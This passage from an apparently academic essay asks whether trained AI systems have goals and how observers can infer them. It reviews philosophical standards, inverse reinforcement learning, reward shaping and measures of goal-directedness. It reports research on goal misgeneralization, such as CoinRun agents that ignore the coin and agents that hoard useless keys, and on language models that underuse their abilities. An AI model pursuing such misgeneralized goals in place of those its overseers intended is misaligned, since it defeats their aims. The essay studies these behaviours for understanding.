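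These cases suggest that goals differ in how much they still depend on the belief that first gave rise to them. That is a problem for Wentworth and Lorell's proposal if Ngo is right about how goals develop, because a sub-goal is accommodating only as long as the agent would give it up when it stopped serving the goal above it. If Ana kept going to the bus stop for its own sake, she would no longer have that reason to stop when the trip made her miss the film.

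## What a trained system must have to count as having goals

Ana clearly has goals, so the only questions about her have been how she ranks them and what she infers from them. A trained system, which is an AI system that learned its behaviour instead of following rules a programmer wrote, may not have any. Philosophers have proposed several standards for deciding whether it does, and a system could meet some of them without ranking goals or inferring sub-goals. Meeting one of these weaker standards is therefore not by itself a reason to expect the system to plan.

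### Learning from the effects of outputs

By one standard, whether a system has goals depends on how it learned its behavior. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces agents with goals and supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, a system responds to an input and then receives the correct answer, which determines how its settings change. In reinforcement learning, it receives only a reward, and its output affects its next input.

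Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour governed by thought. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets Dretske's conditions. It learns to peck when it is in a certain internal state because that state correlates with red pellets. But AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets the same conditions. It learned to answer "panda" in response to a certain internal pattern because that pattern correlates with pictures of pandas. Butlin thinks AlexNet pursues no goal. Like a heart, which is not an agent, it only performs a function.

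AlexNet cannot learn to produce an output for the sake of what it makes possible later, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A system that plays an Atari game, by contrast, may have to make a move that scores nothing to reach a position where it can score. Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Through a process that involves learning, it has come to respond to different inputs with different outputs, at least some of the time.
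- That process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and has the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

In Butlin's sense, all agents, and only agents, have goals. The Q-learner that repeated Ana's trip qualifies because leaving home gained its value from a reward that came two steps later. It would qualify even if the film were the only thing that ever brought a reward and the learner had no belief about where the bus went. So the standard requires neither ranking nor practical inference. Butlin says he is not trying to describe what it is to have a goal in mind, or to act for a goal rather than from habit.

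The conditions exclude some systems that resemble agents. A program that plans a route using a map its programmer supplied is excluded because it has not learned anything. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is excluded because pulling one lever does not change the situation it faces next. A system that has stopped learning still counts, because its outputs result from the earlier learning.

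Butlin also considers a case in which an engineer records what the Q-learner does in each situation and uses supervised learning to train a second network on the record. Both systems leave home, board the bus and enter the cinema, but Butlin counts only the Q-learner as an agent, because the copy's training did not depend on where each action led. The value of catching the bus explains the copy's behaviour only because it explains the data the copy learned from.

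This is a problem for anyone who wants to use goals to predict behaviour, since the two systems behave alike in every situation the record covers. Butlin replies that standards based on reasoning at the moment of choice also have a problem, because neither AlexNet nor the Atari player reasons much before responding, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons. This is a good argument that history helps to explain behaviour. But the copy's history does not settle whether it now contains a state that directs it to the cinema, which is what a representational realist wants to know.

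### Applying the standard to language models

A language model is a network that first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Butlin denies that a model has goals at this stage. During training, the next word comes from the text regardless of what the model predicts, so the model cannot learn to influence its own later inputs. When people use the model to write, each word it generates becomes part of its next input, but its training never taught it to exploit this. Even a model that learned to look ahead at likely continuations would not count as having goals if it did so only to predict the next word better.

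Developers usually train chatbots further, often by reinforcement learning from ratings of their responses. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, an early example, but does not assess it separately. Whether such a model meets his conditions depends on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, the model seems to meet both conditions, since an early word changes the input for every later word and training favours early words that lead to a highly rated response. If the whole response is one output, the training looks more like learning to play slot machines, because the model gives a response, receives a rating and moves on to an unrelated prompt. Treating the whole response as one output should be taken seriously, since Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of translation systems.

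Butlin's later verdict is a qualified yes, according to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université. The slides list chatbots without further training as borderline, because the answer depends on how systematically they learn from the text in their context. Reinforcement learning makes a chatbot sensitive to instrumental value from word to word, but the training covers single prompts, not whole conversations. Butlin is more confident about systems that combine a language model with a memory, reflection and explicit lists of goals. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, one reason to doubt that such systems are agents at all is that they select their outputs by querying a language model.

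The length of the training episode affects which goals a system could have. Ratings of single responses could teach a chatbot to build towards a good final sentence, but not to ask a question now because the answer will be useful three exchanges later. If a system instead writes code, runs it, reads the errors and receives a reward only when the program works, Butlin's conditions would support attributing to it a goal that extends over the whole task.

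Even so, a history of rewards may not show which goal a system has. If every cinema in the Q-learner's training had a red sign outside, the learner was rewarded for reaching red signs as often as for reaching cinemas. Someone would have to move a sign away from its cinema to find out which of the two the learner had learned to seek.

### Attributing goals on the basis of behaviour

An interpretationist would treat the Q-learner and its copy alike if they behaved alike. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) suggest in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism could solve a puzzle about language.

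Some people think language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what people have written and create no new content. Lederman and Mahowald first defend this idea, arguing that even new text can inherit its meaning from human writing. But this idea makes it hard to explain how a model could use a new name to refer to a new thing, since no human writer had used the name that way. This is easier to explain if the model has its own intentions. They stress that interpretationism does not tie such states to consciousness, sentience or intelligence, and that it allows very simple creatures to have them.

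The interpretationist standard requires a system to behave as if it chooses means to ends based on its beliefs, which is the pattern that practical inference produces. It doesn't require any particular process inside the system. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a similar test, in which a system intended an outcome, roughly, if it behaves differently once that outcome is already guaranteed. Suppose GPT-4 tells a user with a heart attack to call an ambulance. If it intended the user to call one, it should change its advice when it learns that an ambulance is already coming.

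In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models have the stable dispositions to act that this standard requires. One reason for doubt is that a model can only produce text. They reply that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could only type would still have beliefs and desires.

They also cite a study of bargaining games, including the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder, and ChatGPT-4 tended to request less as the responder if it had previously played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that models can use game theory when dealing with other agents. But these results are weak evidence of goals, because a model could produce the same changes by imitating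 how people write about fairness after seeing both sides.

Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and programming tools, provide stronger evidence. They break a task into sub-goals, write and test code across several files, and change their approach when a plan fails. Ana behaves similarly when she misses her bus and looks for a taxi.

Goldstein and Levinstein still see reasons for caution, since users set the agents' goals and each session begins with no memory of the last. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training produces shallow tendencies instead of real deliberation. An agent's apparent goals might then be a patchwork produced by its training, its standing instructions and its user's requests. It does not matter much that goals come from a user or last only one session. The report and the film are both Ana's goals this evening, even if her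 manager gave her the report and she will no longer want to see the film tomorrow. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because a system with no settled priorities among its tendencies may have no set of goals that explains its behaviour.

Murray Shanahan and others raise a related objection, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious. A small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does, so it is hard to see the model as using different means to reach one end. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that a model playing chess has the goal of winning and no goals concerning the poetry it wrote in an earlier conversation. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs.

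These replies differ on what a model's final goal is in the same game of chess. Winning is a final goal if each conversation produces a separate agent, but only a sub-goal if the model is trying to please its opponent. The difference could show in a game against a child who hates losing. A model whose only final goal was winning would keep playing to win, while one whose final goal was to please might let the child win. Without tests like this, the claim that models aim to please risks being empty, since it could fit almost any response that seems helpful.

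*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* makes a more confident case, based on Daniel Dennett's idea of explaining a system by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Researchers already use these terms throughout their experiments on language models, and the post argues they are the best explanatory tool available. That would satisfy an interpretationist, but a realist could accept that the terms are useful and still doubt that they describe anything inside the model.

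### The argument from answering questions

Cappelen and Dever defend full attribution more directly in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever argue that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. This argument does not require showing that models rank goals or infer sub-goals.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in the opposite direction in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intention. They think a language model cannot plausibly have those intentions, so they conclude that its outputs are meaningless.

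Both arguments link what a model does with language to what is in its mind. Cappelen and Dever start from the apparent fact that a chatbot answers questions, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from the claim that it lacks intentions. Each side can reject the other's starting point. Lederman and Mahowald's idea of inherited meaning also weakens the link, because an output could get its meaning from the people who wrote the training text. Progress requires evidence about intentions that does not depend on whether the outputs mean anything.

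### Looking for intentions among internal states

A representational realist would look for that evidence inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein examine five conditions that philosophers have placed on internal representations:

- The states carry information about the world.
- They help to cause the system's behaviour.
- They take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
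- They result from a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, relying partly on probing studies, in which a second program tries to extract information from a network's internal activity. But they focus mainly on descriptive representations, and we can't infer whether a model is trying to win at chess from the fact that it represents the board accurately.

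A model that predicts text well might represent a writer's goals without sharing them, just as Anscombe's detective can record that the shopper wants butter without wanting any himself. To show that the model has a goal, a realist therefore has to find a directive representation that guides the model itself. On a minimal version of realism, one such representation could be enough, with no ranking or inference. Versions closer to Jerry Fodor's theory of mind also require beliefs and desires to work together, as they do in practical inference.

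The philosopher Iwan Williams has looked for states of this kind. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, he describes five properties that philosophers associate with human intentions:

- *Directive function*: an intention directs behaviour towards making something the case.
- *Distality*: it can concern the distant future, such as retirement.
- *Abstraction*: it can leave details open, as an intention to get a well-paid job does.
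- *Commitment*: it settles which of several conflicting desires to act on, and it resists reconsideration.
- *Planning*: it prompts the search for means and excludes incompatible intentions.

Ana becomes committed when she ranks the film first and decides to go, and her planning includes the practical inference that leads her to take the bus. A system whose states had all five properties would therefore have to make something like that decision and that inference. Williams does not require all five, because he thinks a state can resemble an intention in only some respects.

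He considers two kinds of internal state. Eric Todd and colleagues discovered the first, called function vectors, by studying how models pick up a task from examples. Given the words "rich, poor, young, old" and then "up", a model can answer "down". The researchers found a pattern of activity that helps produce such answers. When they inserted it into a model processing only the word "common", the model produced "rare". Other function vectors work the same way for tasks such as translating English into Spanish.

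Researchers at Anthropic identified the other kind, output features, which make particular outputs more likely. They gave the company's model Claude a line of verse about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and it influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

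Williams finds some evidence that both kinds of state are directive, because activating them tends to produce the matching behaviour. But on theories like Millikan's, a directive state must have the function of guiding behaviour, and its function depends on its history. A state that arose in training because it helped to predict the next word might guide the model's writing only as a side effect. If the model also learned from text it generated itself, the same kind of state could have acquired the function of guiding behaviour. A function vector that is active while the model is still processing a prompt may only describe the task, because the model produces no text at that stage.

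The case for distality and abstraction is fairly strong, although it is unclear how far ahead these states can reach or how abstract they can be. The poem is the best evidence of planning. A feature for rhyming with "it" seems to activate features for suitable words, including "rabbit", much as someone with a goal thinks of possible means. But *What's the plan?* (2026) points out that even limited planning abilities are enough to handle the rhythm and rhyme of the next line.

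Williams finds that models fall furthest short on commitment. Features for "habit" and other possible rhymes were active alongside the one for "rabbit", and they all seemed to influence the words that followed. Because the model selects its words partly at random, it might end the poem with "rabbit" on seven attempts out of ten and with another word on the rest. Ana can want both to go out and to stay in, but once she intends to go out, she does not also intend to stay in. Williams allows that researchers may yet find a state that settles such conflicts, but he suspects that the problem may be more fundamental, since these networks always have many features active at once and can do their tasks well enough by making one output more likely than the others.

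A system that selects an option at random can still commit to it. The hungry and thirsty mice that Richman and colleagues studied also switched partly at random, but they usually kept to one reward for many trials. Commitment depends on whether the other options lose their influence once the system has started on one. A language model's own text might help it commit, because each word it writes limits what can sensibly come next. Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents often write an explicit plan and then follow it. Williams's examples concern internal states over a short stretch of text, so they do not show whether a written plan could partly serve as an intention.

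### Degrees of agency

Given such mixed results, one could treat agency as having several dimensions instead of looking for a single threshold. Systems could differ in how goal-directed and autonomous they are, how directly they can affect the world, how far ahead they can plan, and whether they act for reasons. For example, a chess program may look many moves ahead but affect nothing beyond the board, while a coding agent can delete someone's files even if it plans only a few steps ahead.

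Such a profile is more informative than a yes or no, and a system can have one without having any particular ability. Practical inference would raise a system's level of planning and help it act for reasons. But because goal-directedness is one of the dimensions, the profile does not explain what makes a system have one goal rather than another. It also has no separate dimension for how well a system weighs its goals against each other.

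### Why stable trade-offs matter

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that this ability should count. He starts from interpretationism, which he calls instrumentalism. On this view, an interpreter can attribute goals to a system only if some set of goals makes sense of its behaviour. No set of goals would make sense of actions that constantly worked against each other, so interpretationism already requires some coherence among a system's goals.

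Realism about goals allows a system to have conflicting goals. The system could contain many states that represent goals and help produce its behaviour, with nothing to stop one state from undoing the effects of another.

Suppose the strength of Ana's desire for the film keeps changing for no reason. At ten to seven it is 6, so the film scores 5.4 against the report's 4.0 and she sets out. At the bus stop it drops to 4, which lowers the film's score to 3.6, so she goes home to write. Half an hour later her desire has recovered and she rushes out again to look for a taxi. She picks the higher-scoring goal every time, but she could easily end the evening without seeing the film or finishing the report.

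Shea calls behaviour like this self-undermining. His example is a person at a buffet who wants to eat but also to keep the respect of friends. Whichever matters more, the person has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way. Without some mechanism for this, a system is less able to achieve any of its goals, however well it calculates the best action at each moment.

Shea adds that the risk grows as systems become more sophisticated, because more complex ways of choosing and controlling behaviour give one action more chances to undermine another. He concludes that a realist account of agency should include the mechanisms that keep a system's goals working together. Engineers who want to build AI agents will need to design these mechanisms or produce them through training. He treats coherence as a matter of degree, because people are often incoherent but are still agents.

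Ana can change her first choice and still have stable trade-offs. The cancelled bus gave her good reason to stay in and write, even though her desires had not changed. The filter in Bratman's theory could help keep her trade-offs stable, since it stops an agent from reopening a settled question whenever a desire briefly changes.

One could object that an agent who achieves nothing may still be fully an agent. If the cinema burned down and her computer broke, Ana would miss both goals, but her actions would still show what she was trying to do. When her priorities keep reversing, each desire has an aim, but it is hard to say what Ana as a whole is trying to achieve. That seems to me the best reason to accept Shea's requirement for being an agent, though not for merely containing a state that represents a goal.

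Shea's distinction also affects how damaging Shanahan's objection is. If a model's priorities change with the wording of a prompt, an interpretationist may find no lasting goals to attribute to it. A realist could still find goals in the model and conclude only that it is less of an agent. But Goldstein and Levinstein warn that the objection also applies to realists if the model's internal states do not reliably guide its behaviour across prompts.

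| Standard | Ranking | Practical inference | Result for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin's learning history | Not required | Not required | No after learning only to predict text; a qualified yes after reinforcement learning |
| Interpretationism | No internal process required, but conflicting goals must fit a coherent pattern | No internal process required, but behaviour must fit the pattern | Strongest for coding agents |
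| Cappelen and Dever's direct argument | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Representational realism | Not required | Required only on versions like Fodor's | Good evidence of descriptive states; less clear for directive ones |
| Williams's five properties | Needed for commitment | Needed for planning | Some planning, but little commitment |
| Dimensions of agency | No separate dimension | Raises the degree of agency | Depends on the system |
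| Shea's unity of purpose | Stable trade-offs raise the degree of agency | Not enough without coherence | Sensitivity to wording counts against them |

### Whether some inconsistency is useful

Stable priorities can also be harmful if they are wrong. Suppose Ana's manager convinces her that work always matters more than anything else. She will never go to the cinema again if she applies this consistently, but if her priorities sometimes slip, she will occasionally go out and may realise what she has been missing. Similarly, some inconsistency could prevent one badly learned goal from controlling everything a trained system does.

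Much of this protection, however, comes from having several goals and does not require weighing them inconsistently. A system that always gave some weight to each of its goals could resist domination by one of them without undoing its own work. If the weights were wrong, the best remedy would be to revise them in response to evidence, which the system could do while keeping them stable the rest of the time. Random changes are a poor substitute because they are as likely to disturb good priorities as bad ones. They could still help a system that had no way of discovering its mistakes, but only if keeping its priorities would do more harm than repeatedly changing course.

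## Inferring a system's goals from its behaviour

Even if a trained system meets one of these standards, an observer still has to find out which goals it has, and may have only its behaviour as evidence. Similarly, Ana's neighbours see her leave home at ten to seven, but she has never told them why.

### From actions to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by inferring a reward from an agent's behaviour. An observer records the situations the agent faced and what it did in each. An algorithm then searches for a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) that would make those actions sensible.

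A simple version of the algorithm starts with a guess at the reward, works out the best behaviour for it, compares that with the recorded behaviour, and adjusts the guess until the two match. The algorithm also requires information about what each action leads to. Someone who sees Ana catch the bus but doesn't know where it goes can infer little about her goals.

Since agents sometimes choose badly, many versions assume that better actions are only more likely:

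probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At zero it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always chooses the best action. Suppose the neighbours see Ana go to the cinema on 8 out of 10 evenings like this one. The odds are 4 to 1, so

β × (value of going out − value of staying in) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

If β is 1, going out is worth 1.39 more to Ana than staying in. Her scores of 5.4 and 4.0 differ by 1.4, so the method seems to have worked.

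### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The inference worked because the neighbours happened to assume the right β. The same ten evenings fit a β of 2 with a gap of 0.69, or a β of 0.5 with a gap of 2.77, so the neighbours can't tell from those evenings alone whether Ana has a weak preference that she acts on carefully or a strong one that she acts on carelessly.

The problem is worse without the assumption of noisy choice. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour counts as optimal. The noisy version avoids this problem because it predicts that Ana would go out half the time if the values were equal.

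But the noisy version still allows β to be negative. With a β of −1 and a gap of −1.39, Ana would rather stay in and write, but tends to pick whichever option she likes less. An agent that maximises a reward behaves the same as one that minimises the negative of that reward. Choosing the simpler description does not help much, because the two differ only by a pair of minus signs. Knowing how a system was trained doesn't distinguish them either, because a system that minimised the negative of its training reward would have received the same reward.

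Even if the reversed description makes the same predictions as the usual one, the difference matters to anyone who wants to give Ana what she wants. A friend who accepted the usual description would buy her a cinema ticket, while one who accepted the reversed description would lock her in with her report. To infer an agent's goals from its actions, an observer must therefore assume something about how the agent's goals lead to its actions.

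### When a sub-goal looks like a final goal

Even if the observer knows that the agent chooses perfectly, its final goals and sub-goals can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a designer wants to encourage a learner to catch the bus. She gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds a bonus to the reward whenever the learner moves from *s* to a new situation *s′*:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

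Here γ is the discount factor from Q-learning. Over a whole series of situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potential is zero wherever the series ends, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. They change the total reward for every course of action by the same amount, so they can't change which one is best. This also holds for a series that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because the last term shrinks towards zero.

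Suppose γ is 1, being on the bus has a potential of 3, and all other situations have a potential of zero. The agent gains 3 when it boards and loses 3 when it gets off, so it takes the bus exactly when an agent without the bonus would. The agent that Marklund and colleagues analysed, which stayed in the instrumental state forever, had a bonus with no matching loss.

The cancellation does not depend on where actions lead, so changing the bus routes would not reveal the bonus, as long as the agent adds up its rewards over the whole evening. An agent that considers only its next step is different. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the bus always gets Ana to the film, which is worth 6, and that an evening of writing is worth 4. The designer sets each situation's potential to the most that Ana could still gain from there. That gives 6 at home, 6 on the bus and 0 once the evening is over.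 Each action's reward plus bonus is then:

- at home, catching the bus: 0 + 6 − 6 = 0
- at home, staying in to write: 4 + 0 − 6 = −2
- on the bus, getting off to see the film: 6 + 0 − 6 = 0
- on the bus, riding past the cinema: 0 + 0 − 6 = −6

The best action always scores 0 and the others score less. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action at each step will therefore behave just like Ana, who looks ahead to the film. If this agent has goals at all, catching the bus is a final goal for it, whereas for Ana it is a sub-goal. Watching them both on ordinary evenings, even for a year, might not reveal this difference.

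Ana and the short-sighted agent behave differently if the cinema closes. Ana compares a wasted trip with a report worth 4 and stays in. The agent's numbers at home are still 0 and −2, so it catches the bus.

### Tests that separate a means from an end

Closing the cinema is one way to break the link between the means and the end. An experimenter can also supply the end directly, so the means is no longer needed, or offer a better means to the same end.

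Suppose Ana has finished her report and has nothing else to do. Her neighbour Bea catches the same bus to the same film every week. Both value the film at 6 and count the fare as a cost of 1, but Bea also enjoys bus rides for their own sake and values the ride at 3. The table gives the value of each option to each of them.

| Evening | Ana | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Bus 5, home 0: takes the bus | Bus 8, home 0: takes the bus |
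| The bus no longer goes to the cinema | Bus −1, home 0: stays in | Bus 2, home 0: takes the bus |
| A friend brings the film round | Bus 5, home 6: stays in | Bus 8, home 6: takes the bus |
| Someone offers a free lift | Bus 5, lift 6: takes the lift | Bus 8, lift 6: takes the bus |

An observer can infer Bea's extra goal from her behaviour on any evening except the ordinary ones. The tests work only because her enjoyment of the ride exceeds the fare. If that enjoyment were worth 0.5, she would do the same as Ana every time. An experimenter could measure how much she enjoys the ride by varying the fare to find the point at which she stops taking the bus.

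A competing goal could also hide Bea's enjoyment of the bus ride. If she had a report to write that was worth 4, she would stay in when the bus stopped going to the cinema, because the ride alone is worth only 2. She would do this even though she still wanted to ride the bus. A test of this kind therefore works only if the alternatives are worth less to her than the ride.

If someone keeps taking the bus after the link is broken, riding the bus need not be a final goal. She may not have heard about the new route, she may be acting from habit, or the bus may serve some other goal, such as meeting a friend on board. To check for habit, the experimenter could move the bus stop. Someone who wants to ride the bus will look for the new stop, but someone acting from habit may go to the old one.

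Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe AI systems that kept pursuing a means after it was no longer useful. In one simulated world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which gave no reward but destroyed any monster that ran into them. The researchers trained the agent in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it in 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which had experienced the world without monsters, behaved almost the same as one trained in 200-step episodes.

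In another case, the researchers supplied the goal directly. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of dialogues in which a computer evaluated an expression after asking for the values of two unknown variables. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. This is weak evidence that Gopher had acquired a goal of asking questions, because every example in the prompt contained questions and a model that merely continued the pattern would do the same.

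A third agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing reward. Its input included its past rewards, so it had evidence that following no longer worked, but it had never needed that information in training and may not have learned to use it. Shah and colleagues attribute goals to the agents in all these cases because their behaviour fits a goal, and their definition does not require a system to represent one.

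### CoinRun

The best-known example of this kind comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

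In training, going right had always led to the coin, so both goals earned the same reward. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents learned to go for it much more often. Similarly, the short-sighted agent might have learned to pay attention to the route if the bus had gone somewhere else on a few evenings.

The test ruled out the coin as the agents' goal, but it did not establish what their goal was. They might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues suggested that the agents were trying to move right rather than reach a wall. The experiments also showed that the part of the system that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it can be misleading to attribute a single goal to the whole system.

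An agent that ignores the coin in the game CoinRun will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent could have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points just by getting killed or stuck less often. It ran straight past the coin instead of seeking it out. The same paper reports that a different algorithm, ACE, learned the intended goal. ACE kept learning in the test levels, although it received no information about rewards there.

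In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one, so keys really were a means to the reward. The agent had trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Like Bea, it pursued the means beyond the point where it helped. The agent could also have learned a rule such as "pick up any key you can reach", which had worked well when keys were scarce.

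### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

These tests compare particular goals that an experimenter has thought of. Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a goal at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a goal by how much better it predicts the system's choices than random guessing does. They take a utility function and build a family of models that pursue it with different degrees of reliability, from random to perfect. For a single decision, these are the noisy choosers described above, one for each value of β. The score uses whichever model predicts best:

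score = highest average of [ln(probability the model gives to the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of available actions)]

The score for a series of decisions is the sum of the terms for each decision. In the paper's example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best model assigns that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing between left and right at random gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, and it would be 0.69 if the mouse always went to the cheese. Ana's eight trips in ten evenings also score 0.19 for the film.

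Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because a model with half the β makes the same predictions. The score doesn't estimate strength or reliability, so it doesn't need to separate them. However, it still doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because a model with a negative β would predict its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that behaviour that does worse than chance could be given a negative score.

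Their most important result for telling sub-goals from final goals is a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose Ana's decisions affect whether she sees the film only by affecting whether she is in the cinema at eight. She must then score at least as high for being in the cinema as for seeing the film. The researchers note the advantage that an observer need not look far into the future, since an agent with a goal for next week must also appear to have one for tomorrow. But it also means an observer can't tell from a high score which of the two Ana wants for its own sake. The theorem does not cover the bus if she sometimes takes a taxi, because her choices could then affect whether she sees the film without involving the bus.

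The method can also find a goal that is too narrow. In a small simulated world, the researchers enlarged the area in which an agent earned its reward and computed the best behaviour for each size. The score for the true reward fell as the area grew, because the agent could more easily reach the area by accident. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest rewarding squares, so its behaviour fit a goal of reaching only those squares.

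The score depends on which outcomes the researchers consider and on the environment where they observe the agent. It would be of little use for text written by a language model, because any fixed behaviour gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly that behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat it as a measure of evidence, and a low score may mean only that nobody has thought of the right goal.

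Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a measure that is easier to compute. They ask how much more likely a behaviour would be if someone had drawn it from one source than from another:

score = probability among behaviours that suit sparse rewards ÷ probability among behaviours that suit random rewards

A sparse reward is available in only a few situations, so an agent usually has to look ahead to get it. Xu and Rivera trained a program to estimate this ratio in toy environments. They then tried a similar idea on the language model Llama 2, which they fine-tuned on mathematics problems with feedback on either one randomly chosen word-piece or all of them. The program could tell the two kinds of training apart from the model's internal activity, even on a different set of problems. This is evidence about how the model was trained, but it is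 much less clear that a model with sparser feedback on its text has more of a goal.

### Measuring the use of abilities

An agent may also fail at a task because it lacks ability, which need not mean that it lacks the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

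goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if those abilities are poor, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose random choices would build a tower 15 cm high on average, a model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it actually builds 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

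The researchers used tasks with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them with an instrument that gave noisy readings. It could take unlimited measurements. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers from blocks chosen with errors of that size. Other tasks required the models to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with interruptions and random failures.

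Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

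The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. It measured more than skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower, so its score was lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The researchers also found that the extra text in longer tasks did not explain most of the Gemini models' shortfall.

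Developers have since replaced the models tested, but the method could be applied to newer ones. A low score is hard to interpret, though, because Everitt and colleagues tested only how well a model pursued the goal in its instructions. If training had also taught the model to keep its answers short, it might stop measuring because it had ranked brevity above accuracy. It would then be pursuing its goals quite effectively, as Ana does when she leaves her report unfinished to see a film.

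In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024) found signs of conflicting goals when they asked models to choose the most profitable business decisions. GPT-4o generally did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it did poorly in a task where the most profitable choices went against the company's values and in another where they were illegal. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o's training to avoid harm was responsible, but accepted that tests of behaviour can't settle whether a model represents goals internally.

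### What past behaviour leaves open

Practical inference needs a conditional belief as well as a goal, so an observer who knew a system's goal exactly might still be unable to predict what it would do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much uncertainty this leaves about what a system will do in a new environment. They assume that the system chooses whatever its own model of the world predicts will be best, and that its predictions about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where people have observed it.

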